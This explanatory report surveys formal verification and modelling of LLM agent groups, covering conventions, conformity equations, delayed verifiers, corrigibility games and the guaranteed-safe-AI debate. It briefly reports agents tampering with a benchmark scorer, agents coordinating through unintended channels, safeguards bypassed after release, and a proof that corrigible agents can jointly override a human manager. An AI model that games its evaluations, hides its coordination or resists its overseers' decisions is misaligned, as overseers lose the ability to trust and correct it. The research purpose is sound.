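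Flint and colleagues ran four models on eleven word pairs, such as "tall" and "short". In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a single agent's preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there was none. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

Flint and colleagues found that larger groups were more predictable. For each model and word pair, one word won more often as the group grew, until it won every run that reached agreement. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000. These sizes may not be true emergence thresholds, because simulations can't rule out a different result in larger groups. For example, small groups of Llama agents agreed on a word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", but beyond a certain size fewer and fewer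 runs reached agreement.

### One equation for the whole group

A mean-field model replaces the individual meetings with an equation for the share of agents in each state, much as the foraging model counted robots instead of tracking each one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a game simple enough to need only one such equation. Each agent supports opinion A or B. At every step, one randomly picked agent sees a list of all the others' opinions and chooses again, with no memory of its earlier choice.

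Let m be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent picks A for different values of m. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the results fitted

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own bias towards A.

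Let x be the share supporting A. The agent picked at each step was supporting A with probability x and now chooses A with probability P(m). If one unit of time contains as many steps as there are agents, x changes on average at the rate P(m) − x. Since m = 2x − 1, this gives

dm/dt = tanh(β(m + h)) − m

The group is at rest when m = tanh(β(m + h)). A resting point is stable if small disturbances die out, which requires β(1 − m²) < 1.

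Take β = 2 and h = 0.1, so that an agent facing an evenly divided group picks A 60% of the time. The equation has three resting points:

| m | Share supporting A | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.973 | 98.6% | Yes |
| −0.203 | 39.9% | No |
| −0.930 | 3.5% | Yes |

If more than about 40% of agents start with A, the group moves towards A. If fewer do, it ends up at B, even though every agent leans towards A. De Marzo and colleagues call this second outcome collective misalignment. A stronger bias prevents it. With β = 2, the stable point at B disappears once the bias h exceeds 0.27. If β is 1 or less, there is only one stable point, and a majority for B cannot last against the agents' bias.

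More than 60% of the opinion pairs tested on Gemma 3 27B had two stable points, as did about 30% of those tested on GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues also ran live groups in which 95% of agents started on the side they were biased against. The equation correctly distinguished the pairs for which groups stayed on that side from those for which they moved to the side they favoured.

The equation also predicts the effect of stubborn agents. In the example, adding 15 stubborn supporters of B to a group of 50 would switch the group from A to B, and it would stay with B after they left. Six stubborn supporters of A would be enough to switch it back. This asymmetry matches the naming game, where the favoured name was usually harder to overturn.

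Flint and colleagues wrote a similar equation for the naming game, using the share of agents with each of the 1,365 possible memories. It accounts for the Llama groups that never agree. When the words are "less" and "more", agreement on either one is unstable, so a large group drifts away from it.

### When real groups depart from the equation

The equation describes the average path of an infinitely large group. In a finite group, random variation shifts the shares by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. Suppose each agent in the example starts with A with probability 0.45. The equation predicts that the group will settle on A, but a group of 24 has about a 30% chance of starting below the tipping point of 39.9%, while for 10,000 agents the chance is practically zero. Small groups are hardest to predict when they start near a tipping point.

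A finite group can also leave a stable point. At the stable point for B, an agent still picks A 3.5% of the time, and eventually enough agents may do so at once to move the group to the stable point for A. The expected wait grows roughly exponentially with the group size N, so it can be short for ten agents and too long to matter for a thousand.

The response curve can also change with group size. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents followed a given majority less strongly as the group grew. A value of β measured with 50 agents may therefore be too high for 5,000, and if β falls to 1, the predicted consensus disappears.

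Baumann and Starnini found a related problem in networks where agents have different numbers of contacts. Their 1,000 agents, running on the small model Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. Agents that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while those that saw 20 of 100 share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When they measured the response separately for each number of contacts, a mean-field model closely matched the live runs, except near tipping points. When they averaged over the number of contacts, the model wrongly predicted that a post would spread from almost no initial sharers on networks with a few very well-connected agents. In the live runs, 6% to 15% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network.

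Which agents interact also affects how easily a group can be tipped. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the 1,365-entry tables to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on different networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, most runs on every network ended with the same word. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o groups of 10,000 always chose "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but chose "he" in 95% of runs when each agent had only four fixed neighbours.

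Passaro and colleagues also placed committed agents at different points in the most uneven network. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they were the best-connected agents, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were the least connected. For most models, a test in which any agent can meet any other overstates how well a networked group resists attack.

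As a form of verification, this work is closest to the drone study that checked decision trees in place of neural networks. The researchers replace the agent with a fitted rule and calculate with that, so they can study groups far too large to run live. A model checker could go further for some of these games. De Marzo's agents have no memory, so a group of 50 has only 51 possible counts, and PRISM could calculate the exact probability that the group leaves A within a given time. In Flint's game, 24 agents can be distributed over the possible memories in more than 10⁵¹ ways, too many for an exact calculation, so researchers would have to use sampling or averages. With either game, any guarantee would apply only to the fitted rule.

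Outside such games, it is hard to find a rule that fits the agents' behaviour. Passaro and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated to tamper with the scorer of a benchmark they were working on. Nobody could have listed every history those agents might encounter and measured their response to each.

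### Correction that arrives too late

A group may also agree on something false, and designers often add a verifier to correct such errors. Looking up evidence takes time, so the correction responds to an error the group held several steps earlier. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed whether such delays can make matters worse.

In Itkin's model, each agent's belief is a number, and its error is the distance from the truth. Agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, some agents always hold the true value, and a verifier pushes the others towards it. If influence between agents is mutual, the network's behaviour splits into independent patterns of error. Without a constant outside bias, each follows

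e(t+1) = a·e(t) − β·e(t−δ)

Here δ is the delay in steps and β is now the strength of the correction. The number a is the fraction of the error left after agents have exchanged beliefs. When that exchange removes almost nothing, a is close to 1, and the error dies out only if

β < 2 sin(π / (4δ + 2))

| Delay δ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β must be below | 2 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.445 | 0.285 |

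A verifier that subtracts half of the error it saw is therefore safe with a delay of two steps but not three. With a delay of two steps and β = 0.8, an error that has been steady at 1 becomes 0.2, −0.6, −1.4, −1.56, −1.08, 0.04, 1.29 and 2.15 over the next eight steps. The verifier keeps correcting after the group has reached the truth because it is still responding to the old error, and each overshoot is larger than the last. If messages between agents are delayed by the same amount, their influence also counts towards the limit.

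The threshold is a theorem about this equation, and Itkin's tests give little evidence that the equation describes language models. In one test, agents estimated quantities while a separate program with access to the right answers calculated the delayed correction, which the agents were prompted to follow. With β = 0.5, the errors of five of the six models varied more at a delay of five steps than at zero on all eight questions. For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation rose from 0.055 to 0.265. But the program imposed the equation, so the test mainly shows that agents can pass on a correction they are told to follow.

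A more realistic test used 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier. Three agents discussed each question with four others that always gave wrong answers, again with delays of zero and five steps. The agents declined to answer in about 27% of cases on one set of questions and 12% on the other. A refusal is neither true nor false, and the longer delay could have made errors more or less variable depending on how refusals are scored, so Itkin draws no conclusion about whether delay destabilises factual answers. To apply the threshold, an engineer would first have to measure β for a verifier that replies in words, and the correction may not be proportional to the error.

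## Which swarm techniques carry over to AI agents and where they stop

Replacing an agent with a fitted rule, as in the naming game and Itkin's equation, is one of several ways to make a group simple enough to analyse. Each of the nine cases so far left out something different, which limits what its results cover.

| Case | Property | Number of agents | Left out of the model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
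| Robots staying together | Liveness | 2 to 4 | Smooth movement, small differences in speed, probabilities | Verdict on every run, for the grids checked |
| Foraging | Energy over time | 100 to 500 | Positions, collisions, unlikely runs | Mostly the share of settings that succeed |
| Swarms of any size | Safety and liveness | Any number, or any above a threshold | How many robots are in each state | Verdict for all those sizes, or a bound on a probability |
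| Agreement despite faults | Mainly safety | Any number, if few enough are faulty | Why members fail, and how often | Proof that honest members never disagree |
| Collision avoidance | Mainly safety | Any number | Robots' size, sensor errors, delays | Proof from each robot's own rule |
| Cloakroom | Safety | 5 | Crowds, larger swarms | None, but the tests found violations |
| Message protocols | No deadlock, eventual agreement | Fixed roles, sometimes with many agents per role | What the messages say | Proof for every answer a model might give |
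| Monitoring at work | Chance of staying safe | Mostly 1 to 4 | All but a few facts about the situation | Estimate from past runs |
| Conventions | Eventual consensus | Up to 100,000 | All but a short memory or the current majority | Prediction for a fitted rule |

None of the three language-model cases proves anything about what the models will output. The robot proofs could cover the robots' own behaviour because every robot in the swarm follows the same small, fixed rule and the modeller knows how the robots affect one another. Networks of AI agents only partly meet these conditions.

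### Small, finite state

A robot in the 5×5 grid model has 200 states, and forty robots on a 7×7 grid have about 10¹⁰⁴ between them. A language model has far more, because its next action depends on its context, the text it is given at that moment. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of 1,000 tokens (about a page and a half) has (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Most of them are gibberish, but even ten plausible tokens at each position would give 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

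Counting and symmetry reduction cut the number of ways to combine agents, which doesn't solve the problem here because a single agent is already too large. Analysing the neural network itself is no easier. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of a widely used software-testing library says that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task, but the conclusions wouldn't apply to the real network.

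But the program around the model can stay small. The invoice agent's program only has to store whether a person has approved the invoice and how many answers the model has given, from zero to ten. That makes 22 combinations, however long the context is.

### Identical members

Counting works if swapping two members makes no difference. Copies of a language model share their weights, but each has its own prompt, memory and tools, so two copies may respond differently to the same message. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats each running copy as a distinct agent for this reason. It also warns that a flaw in the shared design appears in every copy. Counting may therefore not work for a network of copies, and the copies' failures may not be independent.

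If the agents fall into a few roles, a verifier can count them by role, as Lomuscio and Pirovano's tool does for several types of robot. This works only if differences between agents in the same role don't affect the property. Invariants require less similarity between agents. The speed limit that kept two robots apart works for any pair that obeys it, whatever else their programs do. Similarly, agents with different prompts can run inside the same wrapper program, and one proof about the wrapper covers them all.

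### Known channels

Most of the proofs assume a fixed graph of which agents can affect which others. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes cases in which agents coordinated through channels that their operators had not intended. If the graph lacks such a channel, the proof doesn't cover any run that uses it. For example, letting agents delegate only to higher-numbered agents prevents circular waiting. But if agent 5 can leave a request for agent 2 in a shared file and wait for the answer, deadlock is possible again.

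Reid and colleagues count as a link anything through which one agent can affect another, including a shared file system. By that definition, twenty agents that can all write to one folder have 190 links, even if the design shows only five. A cautious modeller would include every link that nothing blocks.

Some proofs still hold despite the extra links. For example, the rule "no payment without approval" holds as long as no unplanned route leads to the bank. But a calculation that treats voters as independent is no longer valid, because they may have compared answers beforehand.

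### Stable behaviour

A robot's controller usually stays the same until an engineer changes it, but a language model's behaviour may change with every update and can also shift within a single run. Reid and colleagues describe agents that drift from their task as the context grows, so a probability measured over the first 20 steps may no longer hold at step 200.

An agent's surroundings can adapt to it too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. If other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, that record no longer predicts the failure rate.

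A proof that assumes the model could give any answer still holds when the model's behaviour changes, but it may no longer hold if an update adds tools that bypass the program.

### Safe members in an unsafe group

Even if every agent passes its own safety check, the group may not be safe. Some properties do carry over to the group. For example, if no agent ever pays without approval, the group never does either. But agents that each stay within their own limit can still exceed a limit on their total. Ten agents that each send at most 100 requests a minute can together send 1,000 to a server that can handle only 500. The designer can prevent this by dividing the total and allowing each agent 50, much as the two robots on a line each used half of the spare distance.

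Other properties are harder to divide into separate checks on each agent. One is corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is corrigible alone.

They start with one agent, which can act at once, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the person, where u may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

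e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A larger β means more mistakes. The agent doesn't know u, but believes that it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In this model, the agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative, which is true exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

The agent waits if it is so uncertain that the person's knowledge helps more than their mistakes hurt. With σ = β = 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

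Multiple agents all choose at the same time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

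In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share the budget and are together worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ = β = 1. Both are individually corrigible, since 0.48 is less than 0.5. The table shows what agent 1 and then agent 2 expects from each pair of choices:

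| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 can improve its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then does better by acting too, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both acting is the only equilibrium without random choices, although both agents expect less from it than from both waiting. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. Both agents want what the manager wants and differ only in what they expect.

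The result doesn't depend on 0.48 being close to the limit of 0.5. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's own campaign adds 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. This has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so agent 1 would wait only if the mean were at most 0.16. Repeating the calculation with other values shows that both agents acting is an equilibrium whenever the expected gain and loss are above 0.3.

If the values of the two actions add up, each agent's contribution is the same whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that individually corrigible agents then form a corrigible group of any size. A small departure from additivity can break this. If an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4 and both acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution is 0.55, which is over the limit.

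In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example with two countries' cyber-defence systems. If both systems wait, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. Both outcomes are equilibria. Each system waits if it expects the other to wait, so a credible signal between them might be enough to prevent the worse outcome.

The analysis assumes that agents know one another's beliefs, maximise expected value and can't communicate. Nobody has shown that language-model agents behave this way, so the theorem shows that such failures are possible, not how common they are. It also assumes that the agents can override the manager. If a program launches campaigns only after approval, the agents can't act without it, and each does better by waiting than by switching off, whatever the other does.

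### What each technique requires

Model checking, invariants and fault-tolerant agreement carry over to protocols and permissions almost unchanged, because they check the ordinary program around the language model. Such proofs can cover locks, approvals, spending limits and message order, but not whether an agent's answer is right. The remaining risk for fault-tolerant agreement is that copies of one model fail together and exceed the permitted number of faulty members.

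Probabilistic model checking and mean-field equations need a fitted model of the agent. They carry over to AI agents when an agent sees so little that researchers can measure its response to everything it might see, as in the naming game. Sampling whole runs avoids the fitted model, but the runs must resemble actual use. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees from runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. No approach they reviewed was reliable, complete and scalable while also preserving the requirements' meaning and letting agents finish their work.

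Proving a property for every group size requires restricting the system's design, because the general problem is undecidable. Suppose each agent's wrapper can be idle, working, waiting or finished, and can hold either no message or one message of three possible types. Each agent then has 4 × 4 = 16 states. The occupied-state method tracks one agent exactly and records which states the others occupy, so it needs 16 × (2¹⁶ − 1), or about a million, abstract states for any number of agents. Lomuscio and Pirovano's tool built and checked a model of about that size in under five minutes. A fourth message type would increase the number of abstract states to about 21 million.

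Such a design needs typed messages, fixed roles and limited channels. A typed message may still contain a free-text field, but the proof must then hold for any text in it.

Reid and colleagues recommend typed messages, which they call structured handoffs, for a more practical reason. In their example, an employee asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with fields for airport and cabin class, the booking could not go ahead until it had asked the employee for both. A model checker can verify that no booking goes ahead with an empty field, but not that the airport entered is correct.

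Restricted designs are already common where mistakes have serious consequences. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that customer-facing agents usually have narrow tasks, pass work on in discrete steps and often run one at a time. These restrictions make the agents less able to solve problems their designers did not foresee.

### What a deploying organisation can control

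An organisation can impose these restrictions only on agents it governs. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, which also determine what a proof may assume:

| Setting | What the organisation controls | What a proof can assume about the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | Roles, messages, permissions and tests for the whole system | Their actual programs |
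| Several organisations share agreed rules | Its own agents, and part of the agreement | That they follow the rules, if something enforces them |
| Open internet, with no common authority | Its own agents' tools, goals, limits and contacts | Nothing |

Under shared rules, no organisation can test the whole system alone, because none can inspect the others' agents. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory joint tests in a shared environment. An organisation can also build stand-ins for the other agents, but the results depend on its guesses about how those agents work.

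On the open internet, they recommend treating every unknown agent as a possible attacker. Agreement protocols are little help there because one attacker may run any number of agents, so nobody can justify a limit on how many are faulty. Organisations can still set hard limits on their own agents' actions and resources. If the program limits an agent to ten payments a day of at most £50 each, the agent can't lose more than £500 a day through them, whatever other agents tell it.

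An organisation may also misjudge which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues point out that a service built for human customers becomes part of a larger network once a customer sends an agent instead. A proof covering only the organisation's own agents then no longer covers the whole system.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what AI systems do to the world, which go well beyond what a wrapper can enforce. Their approach uses a world model to describe how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification to define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to prove either that the specification holds in the world model or that the probability of a violation is below some bound.

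Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. An attacker may always be better at finding failures than the testers were. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later helped reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

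The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that engineers' models of bridges produce estimates, not guarantees, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered bugs in the code, not the landing itself. According to an analysis cited in the essay, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so about 80% would remain even if the software were perfect.

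The essay also argues that nobody can model harm well enough. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation is even harder to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. The same problem arises within networks of agents, since the effect of one agent's message depends on what the others do with it.

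Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and suggest replacing it with narrower conditions where possible. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point and objects that the claims it criticises are broader than those in the proposals. One proposal was for a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This requires a way to recognise those pathogens, but not a simulation of the human body.

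Dalrymple and colleagues address the complexity of the world by arguing that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. Someone has to establish that number by observation, so the guarantee is still subject to the limits of testing. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the more general criticism that someone must still show that the world model matches the world.

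Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage, although explicit assumptions can still be wrong. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true of deliberate plans, but agents can cause harm by accident without an accurate world model.

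The suggestion to model people by allowing each person a range of behaviour in the world model is more useful for networks of agents. The proof must then hold for the whole range, so fewer properties can be proved as the range widens. The protocol proofs treat language models in the same way.

Agents could also learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse and whose errors researchers can measure. However, Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

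The agenda has since shifted towards software. Dalrymple led a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were improving faster than expected. Instead, it broadened the scope of its verification tools to include multi-agent systems that people can audit. The programme's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), confirmed that £18 million had moved to those tools and made cybersecurity the first focus. Ammann also considered it less likely that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

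Neither document gives the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for the change. But that objection is weakest for software, which is already a formal object. AI can also make proofs much easier to produce. Ammann notes that trust then depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the more modest option of guaranteeing only some modules and building larger systems from verified components. In a network of agents, a guarantee for one agent must also hold while the others are acting, because in the off-switch result each advertising agent would wait if the other was switched off, but not if the other acted.
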